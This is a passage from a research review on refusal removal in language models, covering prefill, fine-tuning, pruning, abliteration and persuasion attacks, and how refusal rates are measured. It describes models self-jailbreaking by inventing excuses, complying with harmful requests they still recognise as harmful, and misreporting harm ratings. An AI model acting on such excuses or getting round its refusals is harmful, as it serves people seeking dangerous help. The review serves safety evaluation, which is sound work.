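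This experiment also doesn't show that models usually recognise the harmful requests they answer. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that flags any request with a positive harmfulness score, and ran it on harmful requests that unmodified models had answered without any attack. It flagged 93.9% of them in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2, so nearly half of the requests in the latter two models looked harmless on this measure. These requests are a different selection from the ones a model answers after fine-tuning, many of which it previously recognised as harmful and refused, so high scores are expected there.

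### Prefilled replies

An attacker can also get past refusal without changing the model. In a prefill attack, the attacker starts the model's reply with a few words of agreement, and the model continues from there. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) measured harm readings under this attack on Phi-3-medium, a model with 14 billion parameters. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 1.00 to 0.15, and the harmful requests that the model now answered scored 0.96 on a harm probe that runs from 0 to 1.

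Four smaller models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, gave similar results. Under attack, they refused at most 5% of harmful requests, and those they answered scored between 0.91 and 0.98. In the smallest model, harmless requests scored 0.055.

The scores could not have fallen, though. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, and a language model processes text in order, so the state at that token cannot depend on later words and is the same with or without the attack. Kwon calls the intactness of the reading "structural, not a measurement". The experiment does show that the probe gave strong harm readings for requests the models went on to answer, so a failure to recognize harm does not explain why they answered.

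Persuasive rephrasing seems to weaken a model's recognition of harm in many requests, whereas appending a string of optimised text mostly leaves the harm detectable and lowers the refusal signal. When Zhao and colleagues ran their detector on persuasively rephrased harmful requests that had got past refusal, it flagged 41.6% in Llama 2, 65.0% in Llama 3 and 75.0% in Qwen2. For attacks that used appended text, it flagged at least 91% in every model.

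Kwon also tested whether the harm signal still affects the model's response during the attack. With a weaker prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. Refused requests tended to have higher harm scores, and the scores separated the two groups with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72, depending on the layer. The sample is small and the requests also differed in topic and severity, but the result suggests that a stronger harm signal makes the attack somewhat less likely to succeed.

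A steering experiment gives more direct evidence. Kwon added the harm direction to the smallest Qwen model's internal states while it replied under the full attack. This restored refusal for 48% of harmful requests, compared with 14% for a random direction of the same length. On requests not used to find the direction, the figures were 42% and 13%. Adding the direction only during the first half of the reply worked as well as adding it throughout, but adding it only during the second half restored refusal for just 6%. So the harm signal can still lead to refusal if it is strong enough early in the reply.

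One control in this study shows how easily such an experiment can mislead. Kwon first replaced the model's entire internal state at the start of the reply with an average state from harmful requests, and every refusal came back. But an average state from harmless requests had the same effect. The replacement had disrupted the continuation, and the model defaulted to refusing.

The attack seems to work because language models tend to continue a text consistently. In a base model with no safety training, Kwon blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the prefilled words, and harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left the figure at 64%. If the prefilled words affect a model that was never trained to refuse in this way, the attack does not need to switch off harm recognition, or even a dedicated safety mechanism, to succeed.

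### What an intact probe proves

If an activation probe works as well after refusal removal as before, the model's internal states still contain the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer with access to those states could run the probe as a monitor on a model whose refusals have failed.

A fitted direction that separates harmful from harmless requests does not prove that the model uses the information. The researcher chooses the layer, supplies the labelled examples, fits the direction and sets the cut-off, and so does part of the work of telling the requests apart. Llorente-Saguer describes the fitted direction as specific to the extraction method and does not claim that the model relies on it. Steering experiments such as Kwon's would have to be repeated on the edited model, because the edit may have cut a connection that existed before.

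A probe that still detects harm after the edit also doesn't prove that the model would report the harm if asked. To answer "is this request harmful?", the model has to carry that information through the rest of the network and put it into words. An edit could damage those later steps without changing the state at the end of the request.

Whether the information concerns harm also needs checking. Kwon's probe gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests from the collection it was trained on but only 0.49 to unsafe requests with different wording, so it had plainly learned something about the phrasing of its training examples. It was not just reacting to alarming words, because harmless requests that sound dangerous scored 0.21. When Kwon trained the probe on a wider mixture of harmful requests, it caught more of them, but its false alarm rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous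 rose from 12% to 64%.

A probe's test can also be too easy. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3 and found that a probe for moral content was still 100% accurate. But the same kind of probe had been 100% accurate at all 25 stages of training that Reblitz-Richardson examined, starting very early in the first round of training. Since this kind of probe scores perfectly even on a barely trained model, it has little chance of detecting damage to a finished one.

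### Asking the model after the edit

The same experiment on OLMo-3 also tested the model's own moral judgements. Removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 0.25 to 0.00 on one set of requests, while the moral judgement score barely changed (0.73 compared with 0.75). This is better evidence of a working ability than a probe can give. But the model refused only a quarter of the requests to begin with, so there was little refusal to remove, and moral judgement is broader than recognising a harmful request. The result may not hold for other models, since a related edit to Llama 3.1 made its moral judgement less accurate.

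*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It treats four abilities separately: writing harmful answers, refusing harmful requests, detecting harm, and explaining why a request is harmful. For each ability, the researchers looked for a small set of weights that supports it, set those weights to zero (pruning), and measured the effect on the other abilities. This part of the study used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion.

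The sets of weights overlapped very little. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Every pair scored below 0.033, which for two sets of 1,000 weights would mean sharing fewer than 64.

Pruning the weights used to generate harmful answers sharply reduced the models' ability to write them, even under attack, but mostly preserved their ability to recognize harmful requests. Qwen still called 90% of harmful requests harmful, compared with 99% before. Llama called all of them harmful, but it also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%, so pruning did affect its judgement. Both models' explanations also became somewhat worse.

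Orgad and colleagues had to supply the opening words of the answer to get these figures, because the pruned models often refused to discuss harm at all. Without those words, Qwen declined 91% of the detection questions. Anyone who counted those refusals as wrong answers would have concluded that the model could no longer recognise harm, although it still could in most cases.

Pruning the weights for refusal did more damage to detection. The researchers tried a targeted version and an aggressive one that removed about 2,600 times as many weights.

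| Model and edit | Harmful requests called harmful | Harmless requests called harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | 99% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, targeted pruning of refusal | 99% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, aggressive pruning of refusal | 99% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, unedited | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, targeted pruning of refusal | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, aggressive pruning of refusal | 18% | 12% |

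Llama began to label harmless requests as harmful, and Qwen began to make the opposite error. After aggressive pruning, Qwen answered "yes" to harmless requests almost as often as to harmful ones. On an equal mix of the two, its accuracy would have been about 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The other rows are harder to interpret because a yes-or-no answer depends both on how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and on its threshold for how much harm warrants a "yes". Llama's false alarms could come from a lower threshold, and Qwen's misses after targeted pruning could come from a higher one. Aggressive pruning of Qwen is the clearest case of a real loss in the ability to distinguish requests, because a higher threshold alone should have removed nearly all the false alarms, but they rose.

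Targeted pruning reduced Qwen's detection of harmful requests by 36 percentage points but left its accuracy on trivia questions at 69%, so general damage does not explain the change. Aggressive pruning lowered trivia accuracy only to 64%. The comparison with the unedited models is imperfect because the researchers supplied opening words to those models but not to the ones with refusal pruned. This probably made little difference, since the unedited models almost never refused the detection question.

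### Wrong reasons for harm

In the explanation test, the model received a harmful request with instructions not to answer it but to analyse why it was harmful. The prompt already stated that the request was harmful, so the model only had to supply the reason. A second language model graded the explanations from 1 to 5.

After aggressive pruning of refusal, Qwen's average grade fell from 5.0 to 2.4. Many of its explanations were readable but irrelevant. For a request about pirating software, the objection was that "pirate software" was ambiguous and might refer to games about pirates. For a request for help building a network of hijacked computers, the objection was that the project would be expensive and slow. For a message encouraging suicide, the objections were a typing error and an unclear definition. All three explanations treated the request as flawed but did not mention the people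 it would hurt.

After targeted pruning, the models tended to carry out the harmful request instead of explaining what was wrong with it, which lowered Llama's grade from 4.6 to 3.0 and Qwen's from 5.0 to 3.7. These lower grades may reflect a failure to follow the instruction more than a failure to understand the harm. The irrelevant reasons are better evidence of lost understanding, because the model that gave them did attempt the task.

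The reverse edit, which removes detection instead of refusal, shows that a model can keep refusing harmful requests after it stops calling them harmful. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights for detection in Qwen, it answered "no" to the detection question for 99% of harmful requests, yet still refused 81% of them when they were given as ordinary requests. Its explanations of harm still received an average grade of 4.5. The edit may therefore have stopped Qwen from answering "yes" to that particular question while leaving most of its underlying judgement in place. In Llama, the researchers could not remove detection without also ruining the model's general abilities, which suggests that detection depends on weights the model also needs for ordinary language.

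These results also mean that the low overlap figures don't establish that refusal and detection work independently. The weights for the two abilities are almost entirely different, yet pruning the refusal weights still impaired detection. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the abilities depend on each other indirectly.

### Why the probes and the answers disagree

Llorente-Saguer found almost no loss of harm recognition when probing for it after abliteration, but Qwen's answers to direct questions showed a severe loss after aggressive pruning. Abliteration erases one direction, while aggressive pruning deletes many individual weights and may remove much more than refusal. The models also differ in size by a factor of more than ten. Llorente-Saguer measured internal states and the Qwen study measured the model's answers, so the pruned Qwen model may still have had a readable harm signal that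 it could no longer turn into a correct answer. Using both a probe and a direct question on the same edited model would settle this.

The small size of the models tested is another reason for caution. Llorente-Saguer's main results come from models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, with an extension to 9 billion in one family. Most of Kwon's experiments used models of 3.8 billion or fewer, and the fine-tuning and OLMo-3 results come from models of 7 or 8 billion. Size may change how these abilities are organised. When Orgad and colleagues compared four Qwen2.5 models, they could not separate harmful generation from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters. They could at 7 billion, with a noticeable loss of general ability, and much more cleanly at 14 and 32 billion. If harm recognition changes with size in a similar way, the smallest models may be a poor guide to how removing refusal affects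 the largest.

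## Can an attack lower a model's harmfulness ratings as well as its refusals?

In one published experiment, fine-tuning that removed a model's refusals also lowered its harmfulness ratings by about two points on a scale from 0 to 9. The experiment used only harmful requests, so it does not show whether the model became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that rates every request two points lower has changed how it uses the scale, but may still recognise harm as well as before.

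### One hundred requests, rated twice

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) fine-tuned 15 open models so that they stopped refusing most harmful requests. The models began to answer requests in almost every category of harm, so the researchers suspected that the attack had changed how the models perceived harm as well as whether they refused. They tested this on Gemma3-12B-It, a 12-billion-parameter chat model.

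They drew 100 requests from Sorry-Bench, the set in which Zhao and colleagues had found harmful requests that models answer. They then put each request to the original model and the fine-tuned one inside a harmfulness-rating probe, which asked for a number from 0 (completely harmless) to 9 (extremely harmful) and nothing else. Instead of recording the digit that the model printed, they calculated an expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings, each weighted by the probability the model gives it:

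expected rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

Here p(i) is the probability that the model answers with the digit i. Suppose the original model, asked about the bank email, assigns probability 0.6 to 8 and 0.4 to 9. Its expected rating is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4. If fine-tuning moves the 0.4 from 9 to 3, the expected rating falls to 6.0, although 8 is still the most likely answer. The expected rating can therefore reveal changes that don't alter the printed digit.

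The mean expected rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96. The fine-tuned model rated 93% of the requests lower than the original did, and 3% higher. Chance could not plausibly explain this split, so the measured drop is real for this model and this wording of the question.

Part of the drop could still come from the arithmetic, because the formula gives a true average only if the probabilities of the ten digits sum to 1. If the fine-tuned model became more likely to begin its reply with a word, the total would fall even if the digits' relative probabilities stayed the same. Moving a quarter of the probability from digits to words would reduce a mean of 7.97 to 5.98. Russinovich and colleagues do not report how much probability the digits received or whether they rescaled it.

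### The same model's refusals and utility

Russinovich and colleagues report attack success rate and utility for Gemma 3. Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that draw a response a judge counts as harmful, and utility is performance on ordinary tasks. In the table, the first five rows measure attack success and the last six measure utility. The StrongREJECT figure is an average score for how far the responses comply, not a share of prompts.

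| Test | Original Gemma 3 | Fine-tuned Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 37.3% | 76.4% |
| AdvBench | 4.8% | 82.9% |
| HarmBench | 24.0% | 79.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 11.0% | 77.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 17.5 | 63.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3 | 71.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.4 | 87.6 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 83.4 | 82.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 78.6 | 75.0 |
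| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 60.8 | 61.6 |
| Pronoun resolution (WinoGrande) | 76.8 | 78.0 |

Attack success rose steeply on every safety test, while the average of the six utility scores fell by about half a point. General damage to the model is therefore an unlikely cause of the lower ratings. The largest drop was 3.6 points in instruction following, which a model needs to answer with only a number. In a blog post about the attack, Microsoft (2026) advises developers to run safety evaluations alongside capability benchmarks, but neither kind of test in the table would have shown that the ratings had fallen.

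The model's ratings and responses were already inconsistent before the attack. The original model gave harmful responses to more than a third of Sorry-Bench prompts, yet its mean harmfulness rating for the sample was almost 8.

It is not certain which model produced the ratings. Russinovich and colleagues say the rated model has an attack success rate below 1% on AdvBench, but their table gives 4.8% for Gemma 3 and 0.6% for Gemma2-9B-It, an older and smaller model. They also name Gemma 3 in the rating experiment, but then introduce their next analysis as focusing "again" on Gemma 2. These may be two slips in the text, or the ratings may come from Gemma 2. If they do, the attack raised the success rate on Sorry-Bench from 11.4% to 83.9%, and the original model's ratings and responses disagreed much less often.

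### Three explanations for a lower rating

The attack may have weakened the model's internal recognition of harm, so that its internal state for the bank email is now more like its state for ordinary office work. This is the most worrying explanation, because a developer could not repair the model just by making its responses follow its judgement again.

Alternatively, the model may now use the scale differently and give lower numbers to everything. Two teachers can rank essays in the same order even if one marks every essay two grades lower.

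Alternatively, the attack may have changed only what the model reports. Its internal states could still represent the bank email as harmful, even though its rating no longer reflects them. For example, fine-tuning that rewards a model for complying with harmful requests might also teach it to understate the harm when asked. The same question remains open for the pruned Qwen model in the study by Orgad and colleagues.

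| Explanation | Ratings of harmless requests | Ranking of harmful above harmless | Activation probe fitted to the attacked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker recognition | Little change | Less reliable | Separates the two groups less well |
| Different use of the scale | Also fall | Unchanged | Works as well as before |
| Changed report | Hard to predict | Probably less reliable | Works as well as before |

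Researchers need ratings of harmless requests to identify a change in how the model uses the scale, and an activation probe to tell weaker recognition of harm from a change in what the model reports. The Gemma experiment included neither. Researchers could also ask the model to rate something unrelated to harm, such as how long a request would take to answer. If those ratings fell by a similar amount, the model would probably be using numbers differently in general. Asking the model which of two requests is more harmful would avoid the numeric scale.

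An attack can cause more than one of these changes at once. For example, it could lower every rating by one point and also weaken recognition enough to lower the ratings of harmful requests by another point.

### Rating shift and discrimination

A rating shift is a change in a model's average rating. Discrimination is how well the ratings separate harmful requests from harmless ones, whatever the average rating. An invented example shows why a researcher needs to measure both.

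Suppose a model's ratings average 8 for harmful requests and 3 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. An attack then lowers the harmful average to 6. If the harmless average falls to 1, the gap between the groups is still 5 points. If the harmless average stays at 3, the gap shrinks to 3 points.

If the ratings in each group follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the gap determines the AUROC:

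AUROC = Φ(gap ÷ (standard deviation × √2))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The √2 appears because the AUROC compares two ratings, one from each group, and both vary. The formula is approximate because a real scale stops at 0 and 9.

| | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | AUROC | Error rate at the midpoint between the means | Harmful requests rated below 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
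| Before the attack | 8 | 3 | 0.9998 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Shift only | 6 | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.6% | 31% |
| Lost discrimination | 6 | 3 | 0.983 | 6.7% | 31% |

The last column uses the midpoint from before the attack, 5.5, as a fixed cut-off. The two attacked models look equally bad at this cut-off because each rates 31% of harmful requests below it. Moving the cut-off to 3.5 restores the original error rate of the model whose ratings only shifted. The other model's error rate is still about ten times what it was before the attack, even at its best cut-off of 4.5. Its AUROC falls only from 0.9998 to 0.983, which makes the loss look small, because the two groups were so far apart before the attack.

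Russinovich and colleagues measured the mean rating only for harmful requests, so the fall from 7.97 to 5.96 doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The new mean is still above 4.5, the midpoint of their scale. If the model rates harmless requests near 1, it may still separate the two groups almost perfectly.

The spread of the ratings is needed as well as the two means, because the gap between the means can narrow without any loss of discrimination. Suppose the fine-tuned model becomes less certain and all its ratings move towards the middle of the scale by the same proportion. The harmful mean falls from 8 to 6, the harmless mean rises from 3 to about 3.9, and the standard deviation shrinks from 1 to about 0.43. The gap is now about 2.1 points, but that is still five standard deviations, so the AUROC is unchanged.

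### Did a shared notion of harm change?

Ratings seemed to drop broadly across categories, so Russinovich and colleagues suggest that the attack changed a shared notion of "harmfulness" rather than just teaching the model separate habits for each category. But a sample of 100 requests contains only about two from each of Sorry-Bench's 45 categories, and the published results show only the overall distribution of ratings, not ratings by category.

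A breakdown of the ratings by category would have been useful even without harmless requests. Sorry-Bench covers terrorism and violent crime but also medical, legal and financial advice, much of which is far less dangerous. If the fine-tuned model still rated requests about terrorism and violent crime as much more harmful than requests for advice, that would be some evidence that it could still distinguish degrees of harm.

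A change in the model's notion of harm and a change in how it uses the scale could both lower ratings in every category, so even a uniform drop would not favour one explanation over the other. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on one kind of unsafe content can cause a general breakdown because it acts on a representation of refusal that many kinds of content share. If so, a change in refusal could lower ratings across all categories. For instance, a model's tendency to refuse might raise its ratings, and removing that tendency would then lower them without changing what the model recognises as harmful. Nobody appears to have tested this idea on Gemma.

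Russinovich and colleagues had two other edited versions of Gemma 3 but did not rate either, which could have helped test whether losing refusals is enough to lower the ratings. One was abliterated and had an attack success rate of 99.8% on Sorry-Bench, compared with 76.4% for the fine-tuned version they rated. If the abliterated model's ratings had stayed near 8, the drop would appear to come from this particular fine-tuning and not from the loss of refusals in general. The other version was edited with TwinBreak, which prunes weights linked to safety. TwinBreak hardly worked on this model, raising attack success only to 43.9%, so this version could have served as a control for the effects of editing a model that still refuses.

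They also do not report whether the requests whose ratings fell most were the ones the model newly agreed to answer. A strong relationship would suggest the two changes are connected, though it would not show which caused the other.

### The refusal subspace

Russinovich and colleagues also examined the internal states of Gemma 2. At layer 22, where the refusal signal was most prominent, they compared 62 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones and kept the four main directions of difference between them. They call the space these directions define a refusal subspace, and they built one from the original model and another from the fine-tuned model.

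They then removed or swapped these subspaces while a model processed 42 harmful prompts from AdvBench. Without any intervention, it refused all of them.

| Intervention | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| None | 42 (100%) |
| Remove the original model's subspace | 12 (28.6%) |
| Remove the fine-tuned model's subspace | 26 (61.9%) |
| Remove the original subspace and add the fine-tuned one | 20 (47.6%) |

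The average angle between the original refusal subspace and the one after the attack was 29.2 degrees. Russinovich and colleagues conclude that the attack rotated the subspace, so the new one only partly overlaps the old one.

This analysis is weak evidence about harm recognition, because the subspaces come from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, and that contrast reflects both harm and refusal. The fine-tuned model answers most prompts in both groups, which should shrink the part of the contrast that reflects refusal. The subspace could therefore rotate even if the model's representation of harm stayed the same.

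Removing the fine-tuned model's subspace stopped 16 of the 42 refusals, which may suggest that the subspace still held information about harm that refusal depends on. But removing four random directions could also stop some refusals, and Russinovich and colleagues report no such control. A more direct test would measure how well the fine-tuned model's internal states separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they do not report this either.

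### Ratings that move towards the middle

Ratings from other fine-tuned models show why harmless material matters. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on six narrow sets of harmful material, such as insecure code and risky financial advice. This kind of training can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

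Each fine-tuned model answered 350 questions, and a separate language model graded the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The fine-tuned models graded their own harmful answers too low and their harmless answers too high, and they made the same errors when grading other models' answers.

With only harmful answers, Weckauff and colleagues would have seen lower grades, much like those in the Gemma experiment. The harmless answers show that these models did not simply lower every grade. Fine-tuning may not have reduced their recognition of harm either, because the pattern could be regression to the mean. Grades that follow the judge's only loosely will on average be closer to the middle at both ends of the scale. Weckauff and colleagues could not rule this out. The original Gemma model's ratings were near the top of the scale, so a loss of certainty would lower them for the same reason.

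The study also gives some evidence that fine-tuning can change what a model reports without a matching change elsewhere. The researchers showed each model descriptions of a well-behaved AI system and a harmful one, and asked which it resembled. The models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the harmful system in at least 96% of runs. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the well-behaved one. Yet over ten attempts at each question, these three models gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively.

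Describing oneself is a different task from rating a request, so this is indirect evidence. Weckauff and colleagues suggest, however, that a model that has learned to play a malicious character may grade harmful answers leniently because such a character would consider them normal. Its ratings would then fall even if it could still recognise the harm.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when every training example is harmless. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using internal measurements that distinguish a shift from a loss of discrimination.

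The harm direction is the average state for harmless prompts minus the average for harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order, so a higher score here means that a prompt looks less harmful. After fine-tuning, the scores of harmful prompts rose slightly from the middle layers onwards but stayed close to zero. Scores along a second direction, which separates complying responses from refusals, rose much more. The sizes of the two scores are not strictly comparable because they use different directions, but the pattern suggests that the model became more compliant while its representation of harm changed little.

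The rise in the harm score is an internal counterpart to the fall in Gemma's ratings. Zhang and colleagues recognised that the rise alone could not show whether the model had begun to treat harmful prompts as harmless, so they plotted its internal states for harmful and harmless prompts in two dimensions. The groups remained clearly apart after fine-tuning. This looks like a small shift with no obvious loss of discrimination, although a modest loss might not be visible in the plots they relied on. In the invented example, the groups with means of 6 and 3 would also look clearly separate.

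### When a model reasons its way to an answer

Training on mathematics or code can have a similar effect. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models that had been trained on such material to write out their reasoning. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts, the attack success rate was below 5% for the original models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning versions. Yet the reasoning models classified 95% to 99% of the prompts as unsafe when asked whether each was safe or unsafe.

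This result is compatible with the lower ratings in the Gemma experiment, because a model's ratings can fall without changing its safe-or-unsafe answers. Gemma's mean rating after the attack was still in the upper half of the scale, so it might also have called most of the requests unsafe if asked. Both experiments are limited by using only harmful prompts, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100% on the safe-or-unsafe test.

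Yong and Bach also found that the internal signal for harm can fall while a model reasons. When one model was asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, it reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. They call such reasoning self-jailbreaking. In more than 85% of the cases they found, the model's reasoning also included a correct statement that the request was harmful or illegal.

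To measure the effect of these excuses, Yong and Bach examined 102 examples from the reasoning model s1.1-7B. They recorded the model's position along internal directions for perceived harm and compliance before and after each excuse. For comparison, they kept the earlier reasoning unchanged and made the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse.

| Sentence | Change in perceived harm | Change in compliance |
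|---|---|---|
| Contains an excuse | −2.9 | +3.1 |
| Rewritten without an excuse | +0.1 | −0.2 |

These are distances along internal directions, so a change of 2.9 can't be compared with a two-point fall in a rating. Because the earlier reasoning was identical, the comparison is good evidence that the excuse caused the change. Adding the perceived-harm direction to the model's internal states after the excuse also made it refuse more often, so the lower harm signal appears to contribute to the harmful answer.

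The result therefore depends on when harm recognition is measured. A reasoning model may call a request unsafe when asked directly, yet have a much weaker harm signal by the time it starts to answer the same request. A rating from a separate conversation would not show this drop.

### Prompts that lower the harm signal

Yong and Bach compare these excuses to persuasive attacks, in which the user supplies the innocent explanation. Zhao and colleagues compared three kinds of adversarial prompt on unmodified models: persuasive attacks, text appended to the request, and longer templates that contain the request and are designed to get past refusal.

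Some persuasively reworded requests had negative harmfulness scores, meaning the model's internal states were closer to those for harmless requests. The other two kinds of prompt generally had negative refusal scores, but their harmfulness scores sometimes remained high.

This difference between persuasion and the other attacks is less clear in Qwen2 than in Llama 2 and Llama 3. The detector based on the harmfulness score flagged all the requests inside adversarial templates in both Llama models, but only 53.5% of them in Qwen2. Templates, like persuasion, may therefore weaken the harm signal in Qwen2.

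Zhao and colleagues also gave the prompts to Llama Guard 3, a separate model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. It flagged at least 97.8% of the harmful requests with appended text, but no more than 17.8% of the persuasive ones. The persuasive wording therefore made the harm harder to detect for a classifier as well as for the models under attack. Some of that wording may also be relevant to whether a request is harmful, since a request for a fake bank email is more likely to be harmless if it is for a company's security training. In the Gemma experiment, both versions of the model rated the same requests, so wording cannot explain the lower ratings.

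## What does a refusal rate count, and what does it miss?

Two teams can get different refusal rates from the same responses because classifiers and judges differ in what they count as a refusal. The rate also does not measure how much harm the remaining responses do. If the test includes no harmless requests, a model that refuses everything can look safe.

### How a response becomes a refusal

*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing applications built on language models, lists three common ways to detect refusals. The simplest is to search a response for stock phrases, as Zhao and colleagues did. The second is to use a classifier trained on examples of refusals. The third is to use a general-purpose language model as a judge, which labels the response according to written instructions. WildGuard, a language model trained to label refusals and harmful content, falls between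 the last two.

A search for stock phrases can miss refusals and can count compliant replies as refusals. Suppose the model in the bank example replies, "I'm worried about what this could do to her. Her bank's fraud team can help." A person would call this a refusal, but the search would miss it because it contains no stock phrase. If the model instead replies, "I cannot help with fraud, but here is a sample for staff training," and then writes the whole email, the search would count the reply as a refusal.

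For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 responses from 32 models, and the researchers compared their labels with the results of a search for 31 phrases. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Phrase search: refusal | Phrase search: answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: refusal | 53 | 41 | 94 |
| People: answer | 4 | 102 | 106 |
| Total | 57 | 143 | 200 |

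The refusal rate is 47% according to the people and 28.5% according to the phrase search. The two methods agree on 155 of the 200 responses, or 77.5%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both methods assigned labels at random, at the rates in the table, they would agree on 0.47 × 0.285 + 0.53 × 0.715 = 51.3% of responses. So κ = (0.775 − 0.513) ÷ (1 − 0.513) = 0.54, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A judge model trained for Sorry-Bench reached a κ of 0.80 on the same responses, almost the same as the 0.81 between the two people.

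### Same responses, different rates

*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) reports a similar gap in a much larger model, the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3-Flash, after an edit that removed most of its refusals. On StrongREJECT, a phrase-based classifier gave a refusal rate of 27.3%, while a judge model gave 38.0%. On the 50 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, the rates were 34.0% and 48.0%. The phrase-based classifier checks only how a response opens, so it misses replies that express concern and direct the user to help.

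Phrase matching can also count too many refusals. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared phrase matching with WildGuard on 40,824 responses to harmful prompts from 42 edited models. Searching the full responses for phrases gave a refusal rate of 39.9%, while WildGuard gave 31.5%. Long answers that WildGuard classified as compliance often contained a warning or disclaimer near the end that matched the phrase list. When Young searched only the first 100 tokens, the phrase-based rate fell to 32.0%, but on individual models the two methods' rates still differed by an average of 7 percentage points. Young had no human labels for these responses, so we don't know which method was more accurate.

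Editing a model's internal signals can also change how it refuses. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, asked Gemma 2 a small set of questions about itself that it normally declines to answer, such as what its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contains. They weakened one internal signal linked to these refusals. A phrase-based classifier labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a judge model labelled it a formal refusal, a deflection or neither.

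| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 100% | 35% |
| Judge, formal refusals only | 65% | 40% |
| Judge, formal refusals and deflections | 100% | 90% |

The edit reduced refusal by 65, 25 or 10 percentage points, depending on the measure. The model still disclosed little, so most of the change was in its wording. The researchers used at most 20 questions of this kind. The questions were not harmful, so these figures don't measure how often Gemma 2 refuses harmful requests.

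### Where a judge is least reliable

The judge's instructions determine how borderline responses are counted, and they differ between studies. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it discusses the harmful subject but leaves out the usable details, and treats a request for clarification as ambiguous. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) counts the offer of a safe alternative as a refusal. A model that often offers alternatives will have a higher refusal rate under that rule than under one that requires an explicit refusal.

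People also find the borderline cases hard. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 95.8% of responses. Agreement was 97.2% for refusals but only 48.6% for partial refusals. The overall figure is high mainly because 86% of the responses were refusals, which are easy to label.

WildGuard does well on ordinary models. Joad and colleagues found that it matched human labels on 96.3% of responses, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching, although they counted only responses on which the annotators agreed. In *PatchBench* (2026), which also included edited models, it matched the majority label of three annotators on 92.6% of 202 responses. It missed a refusal in 5.4% of those responses and reported a false one in 2.0%, so it would underestimate the sample's refusal rate by about 3.4 percentage points.

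A judge that works well on one kind of response may not work on another kind or in another language. Young found that κ between phrase matching and WildGuard was 0.73 for the original models but only 0.39 for the edited ones, so at least one of the two became much less reliable. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, native speakers reviewed a judge's labels in five Indian languages. Agreement ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 in four languages but was only 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. Anyone testing an edited model, or a model in a new language, needs to check the judge again on responses of that kind.

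### Answers that do no harm

A model that doesn't refuse may still give a vague, wrong or useless answer. Young found that WildGuard labelled 32.3% of responses to harmful prompts from 32 edited versions of eight models as refusals. HarmBench's classifier labelled 75.1% of the rest as harmful. So about 51% of all the responses were harmful answers, and about 17% were neither refusals nor harmful. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would have given an attack success rate of 68%.

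Some harm classifiers also treat a response as harmful just because the model didn't refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the DataShield team) tested one on responses to harmless prompts, so any attack it detected was an error. It labeled 61% to 70% of the responses as successful attacks. On harmful prompts, the attack success rate it gave was within one percentage point of the share of prompts the model did not refuse. Because the classifier was detecting whether the model had answered, the researchers reported no attack success rates.

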